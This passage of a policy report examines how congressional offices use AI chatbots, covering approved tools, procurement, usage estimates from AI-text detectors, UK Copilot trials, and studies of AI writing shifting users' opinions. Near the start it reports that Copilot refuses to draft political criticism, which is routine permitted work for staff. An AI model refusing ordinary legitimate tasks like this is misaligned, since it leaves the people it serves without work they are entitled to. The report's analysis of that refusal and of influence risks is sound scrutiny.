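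Criticizing politicians is a large part of a congressional office's legitimate work. A press secretary may need a statement on why the president's budget would harm the district, and a committee aide may need an opening speech that criticizes a cabinet secretary's record. The refusal to write such criticism probably hurts the minority party more, since it controls little of the agenda and spends much of its time objecting.

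Aides can easily get around the filter. They can ask Copilot for a neutral list of the budget's cuts and then write the attack by hand, which may even produce a better statement, or they can switch to ChatGPT or Claude. If many switch, the House loses part of the benefit of keeping its work inside one Microsoft system, which was a reason officials gave for choosing Copilot. It is not publicly known whether the Senate's Copilot Chat has the same filter.

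### The two chambers compared

In June 2026, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation listed for AEI the tools each chamber had approved. Wilson had earlier described the Senate's data tiers to FedScoop.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro, Claude Pro | Copilot Chat, Gemini, ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Data allowed | Depends on the task; no constituent information | Official Senate data, with advice against entering personal information |
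| Approval | CAO reviews, House Administration Committee approves | CIO approves, with the AI Governance Board's support |
| Office's own policy | Required for Copilot, at least in theory | Encouraged |
| Training | Sessions run by Microsoft since February 2026 | Copilot Chat course linked in the March memo |
| Who pays | House centrally for Copilot; offices for many ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions | SAA, for Copilot Chat and one other license per employee |
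| Published | Summary of the policy, committee reports on AI, spending records | Budget testimony, spending records |
| Not published | Full policy, list of approved tools, approval criteria | Full policy, list of approved tools, approval criteria |

The House leaves offices to buy their own AI subscriptions. In House spending records, POPVOX, which publishes data on Congress, found about $112,000 in payments for OpenAI products and $13,000 for Anthropic's between January 2025 and March 2026. Members' offices made about two-thirds of all the AI purchases it identified. One $300 payment went to xAI, the maker of Grok, which is not among the approved tools that Wilson or Roll Call named. A similar search of Senate records found no such purchases, but it may have missed some because the format of those records makes them harder to search.

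These records do not show the cost of the House's Copilot licenses. The CAO paid Microsoft about $2.2 million over the same period, but the payment descriptions are too general to separate Copilot from other purchases. Johnson's office told Axios that AI companies' $1 offers to the government also applied to Congress, and that the office was discussing that price for Copilot. If the offers did apply to Congress, the SAA could have asked for the same terms in 2026.

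The House has been more open than the Senate about how it uses AI. During 2023 and 2024, the House Administration Committee required the offices it oversees to disclose their uses of AI and published regular reports on them. The fiscal 2026 funding package also required the CAO to update two House committees on AI every quarter, according to FedScoop's *Legislative branch sees boost for modernization in government spending package*. But those updates go to members and need not be public.

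### Slow reviews and a $2.15 million proposal

The House's extra scrutiny slows approval. In February 2025 the POPVOX Foundation, through a congressional sponsor, submitted a chatbot that explains Congress to new staff and interns. Ten months later the House had neither approved nor rejected it (Wilson, 2025, *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*). Members who had submitted other tools told Wilson of similar delays. House members serve two-year terms, so a review that lasts over a year can use up most of the time a new member has to try a tool before the next election.

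In March 2026 Wilson blamed a review process that treats every submission the same regardless of risk. This seems to conflict with the House Administration Committee's claim that HITPOL 8 had created a "risk-based framework" with a fast track. Both could be true if the House sorts proposed uses by risk but puts all software through the same security review. In that case, an approved use could be delayed for a year while the software awaits approval.

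Wilson asked House appropriators for three things:

- $1,000,000 for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH, an independent House office that would start with six people and train staff to use approved tools
- $650,000 for eight support agencies to test AI products, including $250,000 for the Congressional Budget Office and $100,000 for the Congressional Research Service
- $500,000 for the CAO to hire more reviewers and to sort products by risk, so that minor updates to approved tools could pass quickly

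The total, $2.15 million, is less than the SAA requested for one year of Senate licenses. Wilson's organization had a product waiting in the queue, so it is not a neutral judge of the delays. Still, the third request seems to address a real problem, because a security review that takes a year will often approve a product that has since changed.

The case for a training office is less clear. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, which works on reforming Congress, told FedScoop that "you can't train your way to safety", because some risks come from how the products work. He compared the problem to cybersecurity, where training reduces the damage but doesn't remove the danger. A model could still invent a bill even if C-TECH stopped aides from pasting in constituents' medical letters.

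Congress does not appear to have adopted any of the three requests. The House Appropriations Committee reported its Legislative Branch bill on May 22, which provided 1.7 percent less money than the year before for the items it covered. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 amendments the committee considered. One included instructions about a project to improve the House's correspondence system, but none of the descriptions mentions C-TECH, the testing fund or faster reviews. Appropriators could still have given the CAO instructions in the documents that accompany the December spending measure.

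In summer 2026 the House modernization subcommittee started a program for aides who build their own software, offering them mentors from the House AI Center and a secure place to work, according to First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans*. Wilson testified in March that the CAO's AI center had no dedicated staff or budget, so it is unclear how many aides it can mentor.

The subcommittee also requested money for Mia, an AI agent that would connect to House systems and help staff find information and complete tasks. Mia was still a proposal, but House members already wanted their own agent, while the SAA planned only to review other companies' agents.

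### Legislatures that build narrower tools

Estonia's parliament, like the Senate, uses OpenAI's models, but in assistants built for search. It began piloting two of them for members and staff in late 2023, as Wilson told the House subcommittee in 2025. They search the parliament's legislative database and the official gazette, so their answers about an amendment, for example, are based on the official record. This should make them less likely to cite bills that don't exist, though they can still misread real ones. A Senate aide can use a general chatbot for many more tasks, but has to make sure it is working from the right text.

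Brazil's Chamber of Deputies went further and built eight tools, together called Ulysses. One sorts citizens' comments on draft laws, which can number in the tens of thousands for a single draft, and groups similar arguments so that deputies can see the main points on each side. Staff would still need to read some of the originals, because an unusual but important objection could be missed in a large group. The Senate has approved nothing comparable for constituents' mail, and its advice against entering personal information would make such a project difficult with the current chatbots.

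Wilson praised Ulysses but warned House appropriators in March 2026 against buying custom AI models through multi-year contracts, because commercial products improve too quickly for such contracts to keep up. The warning also applies to the SAA's idea of running a model on the Senate's own machines. It applies less to a tool like Estonia's, which adds official records to a commercial model and could switch to a better model later.

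The European Parliament offers the public an AI search tool, but in 2026 it restricted AI features on work devices. The tool, Archibot, runs on Anthropic's Claude and lets anyone search more than two million legislative documents in several languages. Anthropic says Archibot has cut the time users spend on searching and analysis by 80 percent, but Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in the figure. Offering Archibot is compatible with the device restrictions because Archibot handles the Parliament's legislative archive, while an AI feature on a member's tablet may handle private mail. The Senate, by contrast, gives its staff AI for confidential work and offers the public no such search tool.

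Canada's House of Commons has told the public more about its principles. Its administration consulted employees and then drew up an AI strategy covering governance, risk, the experience of employees and clients, and the value of projects, according to an account published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments. The listed values include impartiality, which matters for officials who serve every party. The SAA also serves both parties but has published no equivalent. An aide could not use principles this broad to decide whether to upload a draft bill, but outsiders can judge the administration against them.

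The Post found that many US state legislatures have no AI rules. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation.

Wilson told FedScoop in late 2025 that Congress was "falling behind" other legislatures. The foreign examples support this for specialized tools and for public access to legislative records. They are weaker evidence about everyday work, because a successful search assistant in Estonia's parliament shows little about how most staff there write briefings. The Senate is also making a larger commitment than a pilot by offering every employee a general chatbot.

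## How much do staff use AI, and how do we know?

Nobody outside the Senate knows how many of its employees use the approved chatbots. Hemingway gave no count of accepted licenses in April 2026, and the SAA does not appear to have published a count or a staff survey since. In the House, staff reportedly use about half of the Copilot licenses.

Even a license count would be only a rough guide to how much staff use AI, because it could include aides who never open the program and miss aides who use a private Claude account all day.

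Surveys of Washington in general are not much more helpful. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. That figure combines Congress with the administration and federal agencies. It also measures influence more than use, since an aide who only asks ChatGPT to shorten press releases could truthfully answer no.

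The rest of the evidence comes from interviews and from software that looks for signs of AI in published text.

### What staff and senators describe

More than two dozen lawmakers and staffers told The Washington Post about a wide range of uses for AI. One Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions to ask them. Another exported his contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account, which now keeps a database of every reporter he has dealt with. A Democratic aide's office has been experimenting with giving a chatbot the member's past statements so it can write in the member's voice.

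Others use it more sparingly. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, asked Claude to list the news outlets and reporters in a city where Fields was about to hold a town hall, then phoned them herself. She estimates that AI saves her three or four hours a week, but she does not use it to write anything in Fields's name.

These accounts show what some staff do, but not how common it is. They could make AI use look more common than it is if enthusiasts are more willing to talk to a reporter, or less common if embarrassed users keep quiet. One staffer told Politico that AI use was still taboo and that users rarely mention it, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

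Colin Raby, a former AI specialist in a House office, told the Washington Examiner that about two-thirds of the staffers he had worked with used ChatGPT daily. Those staffers were probably not typical, because they worked with an AI specialist.

Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, made a similar claim after a mistake by her office in June 2026. The office had filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that began with a garbled line containing a time of day and the words "Claude responded:", because a staffer had copied the chatbot's label along with its answer. When a screenshot circulated, Luna wrote, "Most staff use it." She said that AI had not written the amendment itself, and later that she had told her staff to double-check their work.

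The incident proves that Claude produced one summary. Luna's "most staff" is a guess, though it comes from someone in a good position to know. The public sees a chatbot's label only if an aide copies it by accident and nobody reads the document before filing, so the rarity of such mistakes is almost no evidence of how often staff use AI.

Some of the best evidence about AI use in the Senate concerns senators themselves. In April 2026 more than a dozen Democratic senators told NOTUS that they were experimenting with chatbots. Angus King, a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats, used Claude on his phone during a hearing with the energy secretary to look up wind and solar capacity before asking about canceled projects. He trusts it more for data than for analysis. Chris Murphy uses Claude as a thesaurus and for help with phrases he is struggling to write. Mark Kelly has tried to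 build his own applications with it, and Adam Schiff used AI to draft a living trust for himself and his wife. Jeff Merkley and Dick Durbin were wary of AI.

Among Republicans, Tommy Tuberville told the Post that he talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama.

Claude was the most common AI tool among the senators NOTUS interviewed, but the SAA has not approved it for Senate data. King did not necessarily break a rule, because looking up public energy statistics on a phone need not involve Senate data. But a count of Senate licenses would not include his use.

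### Decker's scan of the Congressional Record

Decker tried to measure use directly by running congressional text through Pangram, a commercial program trained to distinguish human writing from AI writing. He tested the entire Congressional Record, the official account of what members say and submit in both chambers, and the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses, which began in January 2023 and January 2025. Pangram divides a document into passages, classifies each one, and reports what fraction of the document it classifies as AI-generated.

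Pangram flagged about 3 percent of floor speeches as largely AI-written, and 26 percent of "extensions of remarks". These are texts that members submit for printing in the Congressional Record without delivering them, such as a tribute to a retiring fire chief. Only House members submit them, so the 26 percent figure does not apply to the Senate.

The gap between the two figures makes sense because tributes are short, formulaic and politically safe, and few people will read them closely. Tributes tended to be either entirely AI-written or entirely human-written. Floor speeches were more mixed, and the share with signs of AI nearly doubled when Decker included those only partly AI-written.

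Decker found more AI text in the House than in the Senate, even after accounting for House members' younger average age and for the extensions of remarks, which House members submit. He also found that newer members use more AI, and suspects that differences in staff explain the gap between the chambers.

The AI-written speeches were wordier than the others, used "we" more often than "I", and referred less to specific bills. To compare their politics, Decker had Claude rate each text on five scales, including economic and social ideology. The ratings agreed well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure of ideology based on members' votes.

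Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than human-written text, even after Decker controlled for the member's ideology. The difference was equal to about 30 percent of the gap between the parties. It was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation.

Decker attributes this to the style of the AI companies' models and to members' choices about which texts to write with AI. Those choices could explain much of the difference. If a conservative member's office uses ChatGPT for a tribute to a local charity but writes its own speech on abortion, the AI text will look more progressive even if ChatGPT has no slant. Controlling for the member's ideology doesn't remove this problem, because both texts come from the same member. Claude, which judged the texts, might also rate typical chatbot phrasing as progressive whatever the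 subject. Asking people to rate a sample without knowing which texts Pangram had flagged would help show whether it does.

Decker has withdrawn one finding. He had reported that staff who move between offices take their AI habits with them, which would have suggested that aides, more than members, drive adoption. He then discovered that his statistical model had not accounted for the general rise in AI use over time. An aide who changed jobs in 2025 would have joined an office that was probably about to use more AI anyway. After correcting the model, he found no evidence that staff take their habits with them. The essay's introduction still states the original finding.

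Decker describes the work as a first pass at a paper. Pangram gave him a substantial amount of free detection.

### From flagged text to actual use

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human writing as AI, at a false-positive rate *f*, and it catches only some of the AI writing, at a detection rate *s*. If the true share of AI-written documents is *t*, then:

flagged share = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

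Solving this for *t* gives:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here is what Decker's two figures would mean under different assumptions:

| False-positive rate *f* | Detection rate *s* | Extensions of remarks (26% flagged) | Floor speeches (3% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 28% | 2% |
| 3% | 90% | 26% | 0% |
| 1% | 75% | 34% | 3% |

The extensions figure hardly depends on the false-positive rate. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged one human tribute in twenty, the true share would still be about 25 percent. The false-positive rate matters much more for the floor-speech figure. If members had written every speech without AI, a detector with a 3 percent false-positive rate would still flag 3 percent of them, the same share Decker found.

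Pangram's real false-positive rate is probably well below 3 percent. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested it on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. It flagged none of the novel excerpts or résumés as AI-written, and its highest false-positive rate was 0.75 percent, on restaurant reviews. Epoch AI tested a 2026 version on 495 human passages and found no false positives. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent given the sample size, or somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages.

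Neither test included political speeches. The nearest evidence is in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), which used Pangram to check US and Chinese government publications. Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. The US publications included the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules and notices, and an Army journal. Pangram helped fund the study.

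Members of Congress were praising people's "tireless dedication" long before ChatGPT, and such stock phrases might cause a detector to make more errors than it would on an Army essay. Decker could check this by running Pangram on speeches from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any speech it flagged would almost certainly be a false positive. His data begin in January 2023, so he has no such baseline.

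In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained their own detector on British ministers' written statements and Swedish members' motions. In the earliest period for each country, before ChatGPT, it flagged one document. In the most recent period, it flagged 2.1 percent of the British texts and 6.5 percent of the Swedish ones. None of the texts in either country disclosed the use of AI.

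Their estimates also depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. Counting any text with at least one flagged paragraph raised the latest British figure from 2 percent to 15 percent. Some of those were false alarms, since the same method flagged 2.4 percent of the British texts from 2021, but most of the increase remains. If an aide writes a speech and asks Copilot for a better ending, a measure of "largely AI-written" text would leave that speech out.

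The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how staff use the chatbot. Epoch AI found that Pangram detected all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models were given five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, Pangram missed 10 percent of passages overall and 25 percent of the scientific writing. The Democratic aide who is teaching a chatbot to write in the member's voice is doing much the same. If more offices learn to do this, detectors could show AI use leveling off while it is still growing.

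### Newer measurements

No peer-reviewed study of AI text in Congress appears to have come out yet, but two newer analyses add to Decker's. *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026) gives separate figures for the Senate. Gillham runs Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, and used it to classify all 21,388 floor remarks of more than 100 words from January 2025 to August 17, 2026. The detector flagged 3.1 percent of Senate remarks in 2025 and 6.6 percent in 2026, compared with 11.4 percent and 14.8 percent in the House.

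The House figures, at least, are well above Decker's 3 percent for floor speeches. This may be partly because Originality.ai produces more false positives. In Epoch AI's test, it wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, or about 4 percent. At that rate, the Senate's entire 2025 figure could be false positives. However, 16 of the 19 errors were in fiction, and the rate for blogs and scientific writing was only about 1 percent. With a 1 percent false-positive rate and a 90 percent detection rate, the true Senate shares would be about 2.4 percent in 2025 and 6.3 percent in 2026.

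The increase is more trustworthy than either year's figure. If the detector wrongly flags human writing at the same rate in both years, those errors largely cancel out in the difference between them. On that assumption, the Senate's share rose by about four percentage points whether the false-positive rate was 1 percent or 4 percent. The errors would not cancel out this way if senators' subjects or style changed in a way that affected the detector.

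An earlier version of Gillham's study sampled remarks from 2020 onward, which would have allowed a comparison with the years before ChatGPT. The updated version starts in 2025.

Use seems to vary greatly from member to member. Of the 270 members of both chambers with at least ten remarks in 2026, 80 had no remarks flagged by the detector, while 25 had more than 40 percent flagged. The detector flagged 9.6 percent of Senate Republicans' remarks and 3.3 percent of Senate Democrats'. The NOTUS interviews, which focused on Democrats, could easily give the impression that Democrats use AI more.

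Gillham found remarks in which two senators mentioned using AI. Marsha Blackburn described asking Google's Gemma model about herself and getting a fabricated allegation, and John Cornyn introduced some material by saying he had asked his "friendly AI assistant". Neither said AI had drafted the speech.

In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) looked for em dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 House and Senate press releases, rather than using commercial AI detectors. Chatbots often write the dash this way. Human press secretaries do so less often, because keyboards have no em dash key and Associated Press style calls for spaces. The share of releases with at least one unspaced em dash was about 13 percent from 2021 to 2023 and 24.8 percent in 2025.

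The offices that appeared in the data every year nearly doubled their use of the dash between 2024 and 2025, so new offices alone do not explain the rise. Hyphens stayed about as common, which makes it unlikely that software was converting them into dashes. But new staff arrived after the 2024 election and may have brought new habits. Czuma also treats the result as exploratory. Releases routinely have a dash after their place of origin, and his method for removing those dashes failed a test he had set in advance. Later checks suggested that the leftover dashes did not cause the trend.

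The dash can be treated as a very poor detector of AI writing, with a false-positive rate of 13 percent. If every AI-written release contained a dash, the 2025 figure would imply that AI wrote about 14 percent of releases. If only half did, it would imply 32 percent. Both estimates assume that human writers kept using dashes as often as before, and neither shows which releases AI wrote.

None of these studies shows what the March memo changed. Decker did not compare the Senate before and after it, and Czuma's data end in 2025. Their findings suggest that congressional offices were using AI for public writing well before the memo. Gillham's 2026 figures combine the ten weeks before the memo with the five months after it. The House's share also rose by nearly as many points as the Senate's, although the memo applied only to the Senate. House offices had, however, been able to sign up for Copilot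 since January.

Monthly Senate figures would allow a better comparison, but they would still cover only what senators say in public. Running a detector on the Congressional Record won't show whether an aide used Copilot to summarize a report or prepare a private briefing, as the CIO recommended.

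## Do the tools improve the work, and do they influence it?

The SAA does not appear to have published figures on how much time Senate staff save with the three chatbots, or how many of their errors reach a senator. The closest comparison is the British civil service, which tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 and published several evaluations. British officials also draft letters, summarize reports and prepare briefings for politicians. But they work for politically neutral departments, and they had a fuller version of Copilot, so some of the time they saved came from features that the Senate's Copilot Chat lacks. The models behind these products have also improved much in the two years since.

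### Drafting

The largest trial gave licenses to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies for three months. According to the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Drafting documents produced the largest saving, at 24 minutes. About one in six users noticed no clear saving.

These numbers come from a survey that 7,115 people answered, or about 36 percent of those with licenses. They picked a range for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Nobody timed the work, and people who liked Copilot may have been more willing to fill in the survey.

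The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this design by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no license. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But users had volunteered for licenses or been nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured their work before the trial, and all the results were still self-reported.

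The department's figures are also hard to reconcile. It gives savings of 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 minutes for writing email, each more than the 19 minutes supposedly saved per day in total. The 19 minutes may be an average per task, but then the eight tasks together would save two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the most useful of the three because the department also watched people work. It gave out 1,000 licenses and analyzed diaries from 300 users, who recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The department counted the time as a loss if the user threw the result away or had only attempted the task because Copilot was available. On that basis, Copilot saved 1.3 hours on each report or briefing and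 12 minutes on each email.

The department then gave short tasks to six staff with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
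| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow typist could change any of these averages, but they differ sharply from the diaries. Diary users thought Copilot saved them 12 minutes on an email, but in the observed sessions it saved 13 seconds. They also reported saving more than half an hour on data analysis, while the observed users took longer than their colleagues and made more mistakes.

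The department found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licenses had not noticed any improvement. However, productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so these findings are limited evidence against Copilot. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

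A Senate office could find it easier to turn saved minutes into output, because it always has more mail to answer. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. The licenses also don't need to save much time to be worth buying. The high end of the estimates that assume a license for everyone is $560 per person, and the SAA budgets $106,000 a year for a new position. At those figures, a license pays for itself if it saves about eleven hours a year, or less than three minutes per working day. It is harder to tell whether the harm from errors outweighs the savings.

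### Summarizing, and the Congressional Research Service's tests

Copilot helped most with summarizing in the British sessions. Users finished in less than a third of the time and scored higher on accuracy. The most relevant American evidence suggests the opposite.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research agency, writes the official summaries of bills and has a backlog of thousands. Over two years it tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on June 25, 2026, that less than 3 percent of the resulting summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The political news and data company Legis1 put the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 passed.

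Summaries had to meet standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so one that got every fact right could still fail by dwelling on a minor section. The result is therefore not a 97 percent error rate. The tests also ran over two years of rapid progress in AI, and the overall figure combines results from the oldest and newest models. CRS plans a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which should be a better guide to the tools Senate staff now use.

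A bad summary would also hurt CRS more than it would hurt one aide, because CRS publishes its summaries for everyone in Congress and both parties rely on them. Donfried said CRS keeps its promise of accuracy to members even on short deadlines. She explained in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* that an analyst who doesn't have time for a fully cited memo may call the office and ask what the member most urgently needs to know. When Representative Laurel Lee of Florida asked how AI could help offices answer constituents, Donfried advised her to "go to CRS first" because she was not confident that the models' analysis was accurate.

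Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation had objected to this attitude three months earlier. Robert Newlen, the Acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, had asked House appropriators for $5.4 million for an AI platform, but had also told them that CRS could not risk a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replied in written testimony that no AI system could meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", so the money would buy a platform that sat unused while the backlog remained.

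Wilson has a point about the backlog. Many of those bills will never reach the floor, and the realistic alternative to an imperfect summary is often no summary. But a pass rate below 3 percent does not show that CRS was demanding perfection. If most of the failed summaries needed only a sentence fixed, analysts could correct them faster than they could write new ones, and Wilson would be right. If most misstated what the bills did, analysts would have to read each bill closely anyway, and the drafts would save little time. CRS could settle much of this by publishing the failures by type and how long analysts took to fix them.

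In the meantime, CRS has divided the job into steps and is looking for ones that AI can do. Donfried thought AI could help identify bills heading for the floor, so that analysts could summarize those first. CRS already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyze public comments on regulations.

Some congressional offices are less cautious. Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarizes new bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement. Bryan Steil, who chairs the Committee on House Administration, praised the tool in *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* for costing less than a dollar per analysis. That is a very good price if the summaries are accurate, which his praise for the price doesn't establish.

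The risk of an incomplete summary depends on how a Senate office uses it. A summary that omits a section may still help an aide find the right pages of a 900-page bill, but it could embarrass a senator who relies on it to announce a vote.

### Briefings and research

A briefing for a hearing has to set out what each side wants and why, and the British users found Copilot weakest at this kind of work. Policy teams told the Government Digital Service that Copilot handled nuance poorly, as well as sources with several conflicting opinions. At the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff got only minor benefits from it. One explained that in legal text "it's important that every word is right".

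Senate staff may get more help with explaining a policy than with analyzing it. Wilson told AEI that her favorite use was turning a complicated subject, such as the appropriations process, into talking points that people at home can follow. An aide who knows the subject can check the result quickly. Wilson also described local offices translating federal guidance into other languages for constituents. This is probably valuable, but an aide who doesn't read Vietnamese can't tell whether the translation has the right filing deadline.

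Some chatbot answers are easier to check than others. The Washington Post reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information, and an aide can quickly check a population figure against the census. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. No single official table answers that question, so checking the reply could take as long as doing the research without the chatbot.

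At the Department for Business and Trade, 22 percent of the diary respondents had noticed hallucinations, 43 percent had not, and 11 percent were unsure. These figures count users rather than answers, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed. Staff who only asked Copilot to fix the tone or grammar of their own drafts rarely encountered hallucinations. An aide who asks for facts without supplying a source is taking a bigger risk than one who pastes in a report.

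AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people discussed more than 700 political topics with 19 models. Replies packed with factual claims shifted opinions even when the claims were inaccurate. The participants were discussing politics rather than researching a memo, but an aide with an hour until a hearing may be no harder to persuade.

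### How constituents judge the replies

Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University tested how people react when legislators use AI to answer constituents. Participants read several replies to a constituent's message and rated whether "the legislator can be trusted". A person wrote some of the replies, others were generic boilerplate, and AI drafted the rest with varying amounts of human involvement. The researchers told some participants which replies AI had drafted. The AI replies earned more trust than the boilerplate, particularly when a person had been involved, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023).

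Boilerplate is easy to improve on, but it is a realistic comparison because many people who write to Congress get a form letter. The result supports using AI to answer a constituent's specific question, but it does not show that AI should replace a letter that an aide would otherwise have written with care. In a second experiment, the researchers also compared good AI replies with irrelevant ones, because the models of the time often went off topic. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), which presents a tool for drafting legislators' replies, warns that repetitive or otherwise poor AI text may damage constituents' trust.

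People seem to object more to the use of AI in politics than to the text it produces. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 74 percent wanted campaigns to always disclose when AI had helped write their messages. About 45 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites and ads, and 11 percent said they would be more likely. These questions were about campaigns, and voters may be more forgiving when a senator's office uses AI to write a letter about a late benefit payment. But a senator whose office does so without disclosing it risks upsetting constituents if they find out.

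AI can also change how a letter's writer comes across. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then produced another version of each paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. They also made the writers seem less angry.

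A senator's letter that is meant to sound undecided could therefore read like a commitment. The effect was roughly half as large when the model only rewrote the writer's own paragraph, so having an aide write the first draft would reduce the problem but not remove it. If more constituents write with chatbots, their letters will also sound more alike, and staff will find it harder to tell who is furious and who is mildly annoyed.

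### Writing with the products of regulated companies

Senate staff now write with products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which would all be subject to the AI laws that senators are debating. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, told the Post, "We want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us." The objection combines three claims, for which the evidence is very uneven: that the tools change what their users think, that cheap licenses make Congress dependent on the companies, and that nobody can hold a chatbot to account.

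The claim that these tools can change the writer's mind has the best experimental support. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The suggestions affected the participants' views.

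A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, also tested this effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In one, people wrote about standardized testing while an AI model suggested phrases that favored it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those of people who wrote without suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group. The suggestions also influenced the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of them.

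The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Their opinions again moved toward the position the model's suggestions supported. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterward reduced the shift. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

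*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People who write with an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the AI's. Even writers who disagree with the AI's framing then start from it. Mor Naaman, one of the *Science Advances* researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). An office could easily adopt that habit.

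These findings fall well short of showing that ChatGPT is changing senators' positions. The researchers deliberately biased their models. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts. Participants wrote about their own views, whereas a Senate aide usually defends a position the senator has already taken, and colleagues would notice if a draft argued for something else. Suggestions could probably have more influence on a new or obscure issue on which the office has no position yet.

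The conflict of interest also depends on the companies' models favoring the companies, for example by making a bill on AI liability sound unworkable. The experiments tested the effect of a bias that researchers had introduced, not whether commercial chatbots favor their makers. Decker found that AI-written congressional text leans socially progressive, but that is a different bias, and his method leaves its cause uncertain. The SAA or CRS could test for self-serving bias cheaply by asking each chatbot to brief a senator on several AI bills and on comparable bills about other industries, then having experts rate the briefings without knowing which product wrote them.

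The British trials show how quickly people get attached to these tools. When the Government Digital Service surveyed users after three months, 82 percent did not want to go back to working without Copilot, and 63 percent thought their productivity would fall if they did. At the Department for Work and Pensions, half of the users recalled being extremely interested in a license when they first heard of the trial, and 77 percent were extremely interested in keeping it. If senators tried to cancel the chatbots, their own staff would probably complain.

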